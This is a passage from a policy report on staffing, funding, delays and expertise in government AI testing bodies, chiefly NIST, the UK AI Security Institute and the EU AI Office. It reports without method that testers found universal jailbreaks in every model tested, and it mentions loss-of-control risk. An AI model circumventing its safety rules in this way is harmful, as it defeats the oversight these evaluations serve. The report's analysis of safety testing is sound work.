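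In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and those in critical software, as SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reports. This puts the analysts where they are most useful, but users must analyze the other flaws themselves or buy the information. A testing center short of staff could make a similar choice by testing fewer models, or fewer capabilities in each.

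### How a stop-work order operates

The database stalled because a contract ran out. A stop-work order suspends a contract that is still in force. The standard clause appears in eCFR's *Stop-Work Order*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, and works as follows:

1. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, orders the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days.
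2. The contractor stops immediately and takes reasonable steps to keep its costs down.
3. Before the period ends, the officer either cancels the order or terminates the suspended work.
4. If the officer cancels the order or lets it expire, the contractor resumes work. It then has 30 days to claim a later delivery date, a higher price or both.
5. If the officer terminates the work, the government still covers reasonable costs that resulted from the stoppage.

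*Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, the part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs stop-work orders, requires a more senior official to approve a stop-work order. Extending the order beyond 90 days requires the contractor's consent. Agencies should generally use these orders only while they still have a decision to make about the work. One possible reason for an order is an advance in the state of the art, which in AI could justify one at almost any time.

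The government therefore pays for the delay, but it may not get the same people back. Suppose a contractor keeps five engineers idle for three months at $20,000 a month each. It could claim up to $300,000 if it had no reasonable way to avoid the expense. Because it must keep costs down, however, it has a strong reason to move the engineers to other projects. The government then pays less but may get a new team when work resumes. Training a new team can take months. The database's new analysts were not fully trained until November, under a contract that NIST had awarded in May.

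The clause covers only contractors, so its 90-day limit on pauses does not apply when an official tells civil servants to put a draft guideline aside.

### Furloughs and publication halts

Suppose a center has finished 40 of 93 planned attempts on a new model when a stop-work order halts the contract engineers who run the test systems. The center's own staff can still read the records of those 40 attempts, but they can make more only if they know how to run the systems themselves.

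In a furlough, the civil servants stop working. Contractors may still have money and instructions, but there may be nobody to answer their questions or accept their work. After either kind of stoppage, the developer may have replaced the version under test, in which case the center's 40 attempts would be on an outdated model and it might have to start again.

An order to stop publishing does not affect the remaining 53 attempts, and officials get the result on time. However, outsiders cannot check or reuse the method. The staff stay practiced at running tests, although specialists who value publishing may look for other jobs.

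| | Stop-work order | Furlough in a funding lapse | Order to stop publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A contracting officer, with senior approval | Congress and the president, by failing to agree on funding | Officials above the unit |
| How long it lasts | Up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees | Until funding resumes; about six weeks in autumn 2025 | Until officials lift it |
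| Who bears the direct cost | The government | Employees, who usually go unpaid while it lasts | People who would have used the results |
| What happens to testing | Contracted work stops | The furloughed employees' work stops | It continues |
| Main risk afterwards | The contractor has moved its specialists | Employees have found other jobs | Errors have gone unnoticed |

Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days for reviewing a model. The 2025 shutdown lasted longer than that, and a full stop-work order would last 90 days. A delay that would hardly matter to a five-year standards project could therefore take up the entire review period.

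### How much competence and staffing affect delays

The best measurement of the link between an agency's competence and its delays comes from procurement. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studies US federal contracts for services and public works from 2010 to 2015, across 96 bureaus, the units that make up federal agencies. It measures competence with a government survey in which employees rate the overall quality of their work unit's output on a five-level scale.

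A simple comparison would have been misleading because competent bureaus often get the hardest contracts. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were rated the most competent, yet they had longer delays and larger cost overruns than the two lowest-rated agencies, the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs. To find events that changed a bureau's competence but not the difficulty of its contracts, the researchers used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other white-collar employees. They reasoned that a well-run office has routines that survive such a loss, while a badly run one depends more on particular people.

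The researchers estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in competence (a typical difference between bureaus) reduces days of delay by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and roughly halves the number of renegotiations. If every bureau were as competent as the top tenth, the government would avoid about 841,000 days of delay and $2.6 billion in overruns each year. Cooperation among employees seemed to matter more than their skills or incentives, although the researchers could not separate these causes as cleanly.

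These effects are about ten times as large as those from a simple comparison, so they depend heavily on the method. The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. If the person who died had been managing some of the contracts, those contracts would have stalled regardless of the bureau's competence, and the estimate would exaggerate the value of competence. The survey also measures competence indirectly, through employees' ratings of their own units, and only about 47% of those invited responded.

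The study measures the quality of an office, not the size of its staff. On staff size, Decarolis and colleagues cite Warren (2014), who studied jumps in workload after procurement specialists retired and found that the resulting shortages had an economically important effect on civilian agencies' contracts.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews draft regulations, is closer in size to CAISI. It had 75 full-time positions in 1981, 41 in 1999, and about 50 early in Trump's first term, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget*. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) used more than 22,000 OIRA reviews to study how staffing and politics affect the office's work, and they argue that neither alone explains it. On this view, a president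 who wants a rule quickly may still have to wait because there are too few people to review it.

The large number of reviews reveals little about staffing because they all passed through one office, whose staff numbers changed along with presidents and the flow of rules. This makes it hard to tell whether a delay came from a shortage of reviewers or from a new president's priorities. The argument still applies directly to CAISI, where a move closer to the White House could raise a review's priority without adding staff to do it.

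A long review may also be a good one. In Roll Call's *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (2013), researchers at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that studies regulation, reported that regulations with longer OIRA reviews tended to have better analysis. Reviewers with more time may have asked for more corrections, or important rules may have received both more careful analysis and longer reviews. A testing center that measured only its speed could count an extra month of useful testing as a failure.

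### What happens to quality

The database offers some evidence about quality. The Office of Inspector General examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using and found that NIST had failed to enrich 34% of them within one working day. The office chose that deadline, and the figure measures lateness in the most urgent cases. To test accuracy, three of the office's cybersecurity specialists scored a sample of flaws, with two scoring each flaw. They gave identical ratings for 8 of 69 (12%), although the scoring standard is well defined.

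The specialists were not NIST's analysts, so their disagreement does not show that the database's scores were wrong. NIST responded that its analysts receive several months of training and that it double-checks every score. If the training works as NIST believes, a new team of capable cybersecurity specialists could still apply a written standard inconsistently for months. New testers could likewise apply a release standard inconsistently when they have to decide whether a model's unusual attack counts as a success.

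Researchers have measured the effects of turnover on quality more directly in Brazilian schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. Close elections are partly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A change of party led to the replacement of both managers and ordinary staff. A companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party.

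Test scores in schools that the town controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the median to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Scores did not change in local schools outside the town's control, so a general decline in those towns is an unlikely explanation. But a new party may also change budgets or school policies, so replacing staff may account for only part of the drop.

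Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores when he applied the same method to Chile. He described the combined evidence as showing "weakly negative effects." Political turnover may therefore harm public services, depending on the setting.

Deadlines can turn a shortage of staff into a loss of quality, and a disputed study looked at deadlines in drug reviews. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs. That year Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with other drugs. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons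 or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* summarizes the original figures, and its *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the correction that followed in July.

| | Approved near a deadline | Severe safety problems | Other drugs | Severe safety problems |
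|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |

The FDA immediately disputed the study. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and described the deadlines as guidelines. The FDA also said it could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one of its officials argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before a deadline. In the original study, only 31% did. The two sides therefore disagreed about which drugs counted as approved near a deadline, before considering cause.

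Carpenter later admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. The corrected difference is still large, but it depends on only about 13 drugs with safety problems in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of those 13 had belonged in the second group, the rates would have been about 10% and 7%. Carpenter said that nobody could show that another two months would have changed a particular decision. He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring staff. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still treats the finding as a potential link between deadlines and safety.

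Deadlines make a staff shortage harder to see. NIST had no legal deadline for enriching entries, so its shortage produced a backlog that anyone could count. Under a fixed 30-day review, a short-staffed team might finish on time by testing less. If a full team runs 93 attempts and the model never succeeds, the team can rule out a success rate above 3.2% with 95% confidence. Half the team might manage only 46 attempts. It could also truthfully report that the model never succeeded, but it could rule out only success rates above 6.3%.

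### Short tours of duty

Some turnover is deliberate, as in the tours of duty that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has talked about. Their main attraction is that regular arrivals would bring recent frontier experience, which goes out of date quickly. Someone who last trained a model three years ago may not know which memory settings or tools make the newest ones perform well. Turnover can also break up an entrenched bureaucracy, as Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) noted in an early presentation of their Brazilian research, but they also noted that it can mean losing skills specific to the organization.

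That loss grows as tours get shorter. If each recruit needs six months to learn a unit's systems, a person on a two-year tour spends a quarter of it learning. A 40-person unit staffed entirely this way would lose 20 people each year and have about 10 in training at any time. The number in training would rise to 20 with one-year tours and fall to 4 with five-year terms.

The six-month estimate may be too pessimistic because it comes from the vulnerability database, where an entire team started at once with few experienced colleagues to learn from. Someone who had already run similar tests at an AI developer might be productive within weeks, but they would still need to learn what the agency can legally request and which results it has promised to keep confidential.

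Recruits on short tours may also expect to return to the companies whose models they test. This could discourage them from reporting results that would embarrass those companies, and they could return with knowledge of a competitor's unreleased model. An agency can bar staff from decisions about a recent employer, but in a small unit that may exclude the only tester who knows the relevant methods.

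The Brazilian results are weak evidence against planned tours, because in Brazil a new party replaced many people within a few months for political reasons, and the newcomers did not necessarily have better skills. An agency can instead stagger its tours so that each recruit spends a month or two with the person they replace. The procurement study also suggests that turnover can be managed, since well-run offices suffered less when they lost an important employee. Tours therefore seem worthwhile if permanent staff maintain the test systems and the records, but risky if the recruits make up most of the unit.

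### Which findings apply to a few dozen specialists

The procurement percentages should not be applied to a testing center, because many of the bureaus in that study had hundreds of employees and their contracts were much more alike than evaluations of new AI models are. A small center would also struggle to detect a 23% change in average delay in its own work. If it tested 20 models a year, one unusually difficult model could hide the change.

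The database's monthly figures do not apply to a testing center either, because the database's analysts process thousands of short, similar tasks. The time the database took to restart is more relevant, since a testing center also depends on people who know its particular tools. A center's restart time will depend on how experienced its recruits are and whether any of the old team remain. The school results are even less useful for estimating the size of the effect, but they suggest that replacing people for political reasons can damage work far below the level of the leaders, which matters for a center whose directors the White House can remove.

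A small unit is likely to depend more heavily on individuals. In a team of 40, one person may be the only expert on a biological test or a particular harness. If each specialist has a 25% chance of leaving in a year, the chance that a test loses all its experts is 25% with one expert, about 6% with two and under 2% with three, provided that they leave independently of each other. Layoffs and political purges break that condition because they can remove several people at once, such as three probationary employees who learned a test together.

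## The United Kingdom: hiring the experts first

UK ministers recruited people to test advanced AI models before writing any rules for them to apply. In June 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth joined the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to chair a new testing unit, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the time, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By December 2026 the unit had grown into the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is much larger than CAISI, but the country still had no binding release standard.

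### From taskforce to institute

Hogarth's main measure of progress was the number of years that his team members had spent on frontier AI, added together.

| Date of report | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (starting point) | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not stated | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not stated | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not stated |

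The October figure comes from Hogarth (2023), the February figures from Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, and the last count from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

The total is a poor measure of experience with frontier models. If all 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven each, which means many had started on systems far weaker than those they would now test. The total also doesn't fall as knowledge goes out of date. A count of people who had recently tested a leading model would have been more useful for judging whether the team could write a release standard.

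In November 2023 the UK hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The government then turned the Taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

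### How the government attracted researchers

The Taskforce started with £100 million and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and had the same delegated authority to make decisions quickly. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and knew how to get things done in Whitehall. The unit still had to follow Treasury spending controls and its department's rules on conflicts of interest.

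In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. Pay in the industry had "ballooned," and the top companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. It is unclear how far above normal civil-service pay the Taskforce went to compete.

The Taskforce could also get help from people who didn't want to become civil servants. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined on secondment, meaning their organization lent them to the government. The nonprofit ARC Evals (now called METR) and the security firm Trail of Bits partnered with the Taskforce. By February 2024 it had more than 20 partners.

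Recruits used to working at a leading company also needed models to test and computers to test them on. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access to their models, and the data science team at 10 Downing Street helped provide computing power.

Two early senior recruits had moved on by February 2024. David Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director the previous October, turned to other projects. There is no known official figure for the institute's turnover since then.

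The institute has kept its political support under three prime ministers, but it has faced disruption. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, disbanded its parent department, DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. The institute was still testing new models that October.

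### Six or eight times the American budget?

Two published comparisons with CAISI seem to conflict, because they count CAISI's money differently.

| Source | CAISI funding counted | UK AISI's multiple | UK budget this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | $15 million: the annual appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | almost 6 | just under $90 million |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million: the appropriation alone | about 8 | about $80 million |

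The two therefore nearly agree on the British budget, which is roughly £60–68 million a year at the exchange rate used in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That article also reports that the institute has £360 million in government backing. This is probably a total for several years, since it would cover five or six years at that rate of spending.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would give it up to twice as much money per employee. No official current headcount is known. The comparison may soon be out of date, because the autumn 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not specify how much of this will go to the institute.

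### What the experts made possible

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model that spring, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute with finding vulnerabilities, which is some evidence that its access was useful to the companies too.

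The institute's staff also have a way to influence government decisions. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer considers it more influential in its own government than CAISI is in Washington, although neither can regulate.

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for anyone to use. A standard for releasing models could specify a version of Inspect and its settings, so that two laboratories would use the same testing software. Outsiders could also read the code to look for faults.

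Published results also let governments check each other's findings. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI had independently found a similar gap of about four months for GLM-5.2, so officials could have more confidence in that estimate.

### One test, from design to publication

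The institute chose which harms to study before it built its set of cyber tasks. In February 2024 it announced that its work on misuse would examine whether AI lowers the barriers for attackers in two fields: chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the testers assembled tasks such as finding a vulnerability in a program or developing malware. They sorted the tasks by difficulty, from those suitable for an apprentice to those that normally require over ten years' experience. They also expressed each task's length as the time a human expert would need, so they could compare very different tasks on one scale.

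The AI Security Institute first published results in May 2024, after testing publicly available models in April. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, covers two years of testing. It found that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. It also gave the eight-month doubling time for task length, which the institute later cut to 4.7 months. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham used this research when he warned Parliament about AI in November 2026.

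A standard could cite this scale, for example by limiting a model to vetted customers once it completes half of the expert-level tasks. The standard would have to specify what "half" means, because a model could score 50% by solving half of the tasks every time and the rest never, or by solving every task in half of its attempts. In the second case, an attacker who tried a task ten times would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

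The revised estimate also shortens the time a threshold stays useful. Suppose today's models can complete one-hour tasks and the standard requires a new safeguard at eight hours, three doublings away. The agency would have 24 months to prepare at the original rate, but about 14 at the revised rate.

The institute does not say where the threshold should be. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the *Trends Report* is not intended to make policy recommendations. However, the *Trends Report* does measure how long the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak," a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, and a standard's clause on safeguards could set a minimum number of hours.

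Other tests involve people, which makes them harder to run and to write instructions for. In one study, novices were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked the plans in a laboratory. An agency would need biologists, laboratory space and people who know how to get good answers from a model to run such a study.

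### Access by consent

In written answers to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's tests as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and defined its job as building evidence to inform government decisions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute has no power to block a release, so when the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that its analysis had not prevented the Grok model from producing over 3 million sexualized images, she was criticizing the voluntary system as much as the tests.

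In September 2026 the institute lost some of its access. Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although government researchers had previously received the company's systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

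On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was again testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

The institute's testers were as skilled in September as in August, but their expertise did not give them access to a model that a foreign government wanted to withhold. If a UK standard had required their approval before release, developers would have had to defy the US government or keep the model from British customers until the dispute ended.

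On 12 October the AI Security Institute also published its plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements," but that the work could later inform formal standards. The institute's leaders wrote to Burnham on 30 November that drafts of voluntary industry standards would follow within weeks. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the drafts will cover monitoring advanced models, making automated AI research more transparent and managing risk. Downing Street expects the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

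These drafts will come about three and a half years after Hogarth arrived. The institute links its plans to a commitment Burnham made in September 2026, which suggests that it had the expertise to start earlier but was waiting for a political decision. The testers may also have thought their methods were too immature.

### Legislation in late 2026

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models," according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government had not introduced a bill to do this by September 2026. In August, Narayan had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. In plans published on 1 December, Downing Street asks companies to be transparent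 and offers them the institute's help, but does not propose a bill on releasing models.

The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services, data centers and some technology suppliers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have considered adding rules on AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, found that the October proposals contained no timetable, new regulatory power or obligation on AI developers, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* in IT Pro.

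A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further and ban "artificial superintelligence." Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security by displacing or getting around the authorities. Enforcing the ban would require a test for whether a model can do this, which the definition does not provide. The bill lacks government support, so it is unlikely to become law.

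The LabourList article proposes making the institute the regulator, because it already has the technical knowledge. Developers might then become more guarded, since they can now discuss an unfinished model's weaknesses with testers who have no power to punish them. But the events of September showed that the voluntary arrangement can leave the testers with nothing to test. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive, suggested to IT Pro that the UK consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That would give the institute some leverage if developers valued British customers enough to comply.

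### Do recruits from AI companies share their assumptions?

Most people with frontier experience gained it at the companies whose models a standard would restrict. Leung came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director in 2024, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with this background might assume that a developer should release a dangerous model once it has added safeguards, where an outsider would ask whether to release it at all. They might also be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues.

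Matt Clifford's career shows how close government and the AI industry are. He was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Narayan. Clifford was not one of the institute's testers, so his case is not evidence that its tests are biased.

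Defenders of the institute can point out that the Taskforce's appointees had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and, when they left, government rules on later jobs. The institute's leaders have also included academics and people from the security services. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency, became interim director.

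The institute's record is better evidence of its independence from the companies than its rules are, but some of that record is weaker than it looks. In its November letter, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has also called for stronger checks, so such a warning does not prove independence. Much of the letter's data also came from developers' own estimates. Findings against particular products are stronger evidence. The institute has published that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, a result no developer would choose to advertise.

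Even those findings help developers, who can repair the weaknesses. Former laboratory staff would find it harder to recommend against a release that a company badly wanted, and there is no publicly known case of the institute doing so. A government worried about this could have the recruits design and run the tests, since few others can, and have people without ties to the companies set the threshold. The testers would then have to justify their methods to colleagues who had never worked at a laboratory and might question things that everyone there accepts.

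## The European Union: having outside experts and committees draft the text

The European Union had a binding law on advanced AI before it had many people who could test a model, the reverse of what happened in the United Kingdom. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their models' risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not name a test, a harness or a threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, turned to outsiders for these details. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in about nine months. A committee of European standards bodies has spent more than three years on standards for other kinds of AI system.

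### Why the Act leaves out the technical detail

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the methods to standards bodies. Legislators can then agree on a requirement without understanding every test, and specialists can revise the tests without a new law. Being able to revise the tests matters a great deal for AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so tests written then would have been of little use for frontier models by the time the law took effect.

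A *harmonised standard* is a technical text that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the text meets the legal requirements and, if it does, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement unless they find evidence that it has not.

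A *code of practice* has less legal force. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that do not sign have to show compliance in some other way. Developers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for such models exists.

The Code has three chapters with separate authors, according to the European Commission. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. That chapter is the closest thing the EU has to a release standard.

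### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024 and divided the work among four groups. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine people who led the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Another is Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was the only frontier AI researcher in the UK's technology department in 2023.

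The chairs published successive drafts, and working group members and other observers commented on them in writing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comments until 30 March 2025, with a final round of drafting to follow. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, which gave the chairs less than five weeks after comments closed to finish. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the developers' duties began.

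The short notice did less harm because the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Nine months is quick for a text with this many contributors, and the EU got authors it might never have persuaded to become civil servants. But the chairs had no power to enforce what they wrote, so the Commission still needed staff who could tell whether a developer had complied with the text.

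### What the safety chapter requires before release

A developer that signs the chapter writes a *Safety and Security Framework* explaining how it manages risk in general. It then writes a *Model Report* explaining how it applied that framework to one model and why it considers the model safe enough to release. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

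The table compares the chapter with the elements of a release standard.

| Element | What the chapter requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Assess weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Which further risks to add |
| Threshold | Define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | What each tier contains and which tiers are acceptable |
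| Margin for error | Include a safety margin | Its size |
| Elicitation | Match the effort that realistic attackers could make | Harness, token budget and fine-tuning |
| Attempts and scoring | Run rigorous tests | Number of attempts; what counts as a success |
| Testers | Use qualified external evaluators, with exceptions | Choice of evaluator |
| Decision | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | The decision itself |
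| Reporting | Give the AI Office a Model Report | Most of what the public sees |

A *risk tier* is a level of capability that the developer defines in advance. Suppose one company decides that a model is acceptable if it takes over a simulated corporate network in fewer than 50% of its attempts, and another sets the limit at 20%. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts is acceptable only at the first company. Both companies have followed the chapter, because each defined a measurable tier and kept to it.

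The chapter is therefore mostly a process standard. It still requires more than many companies' own policies did, because a developer has to explain its tiers to a regulator that can demand the evidence. It also covers several points that inexperienced authors tend to miss, such as elicitation and the margin for error, which suggests the chairs knew how such tests go wrong.

A developer is exempt from the rule on external evaluators if it shows that its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers that do need an evaluator choose their own, so Anthropic could have withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026 and still complied, provided another qualified body tested the model.

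The AI Office does not approve a model before release. It receives the developer's report and can object afterwards, so a model may reach customers before the Office has finished reading the report and found any mistakes in it. The delay matters most for models with open weights.

### Could a regulator apply the wording?

A summary by the law firm Kennedys includes some of the chapter's main phrases, three of which show how much the regulator has to know.

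The first is that systemic risks must be "acceptable." An official without technical training could check whether the developer defined its tiers before testing and whether the reported score fell below the limit. To argue that the limit itself was too high, the official would need evidence about how success in a simulation relates to attacks on real companies. The developer would probably have more of that evidence than anyone else.

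Signatories must also adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. An advantage of this wording is that the requirement becomes stricter as testing improves, without anyone redrafting the Code. After OpenAI's findings on ARC-AGI-3, for example, a developer whose safety tests used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning would have trouble calling its method state of the art. But the AI Office would have to know about the problem and recognize it in the developer's records. And since only a few companies build frontier models, what counts as state of the art depends heavily on their choices.

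The framework needs to contain only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes. A sentence such as "We test every model for dangerous cyber capabilities with industry-leading tools" arguably meets this requirement, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it. The details matter more in the Model Report, where the AI Office can ask about the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget. Officials can therefore apply all three phrases only if some of them could have designed the tests themselves.

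### The committee that writes standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act's harmonised standards come from JTC 21, a joint technical committee on AI set up by two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC. These standards support the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The standards do not govern the release of frontier models, although reports about "delayed AI Act standards" can give that impression.

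The committee's record is still useful to a government that might ask a similar body to write a release standard. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that they would not be ready until 2026. The IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* later gave the end of 2026 as the new target.

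CEN and CENELEC consist of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and hundreds of experts work on the AI standards. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who has followed the work closely, calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. He blames the delay on the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards organizations, and the need for consensus among very different groups. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in international standards, so the committee could not simply adopt an existing text.

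The committee's members had difficulties before they began arguing over tests. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found in 2024 that they often struggled to agree on which new documents to write and what each should cover. Later they also disagreed about working methods and who could participate. A complainant questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it, and the matter reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

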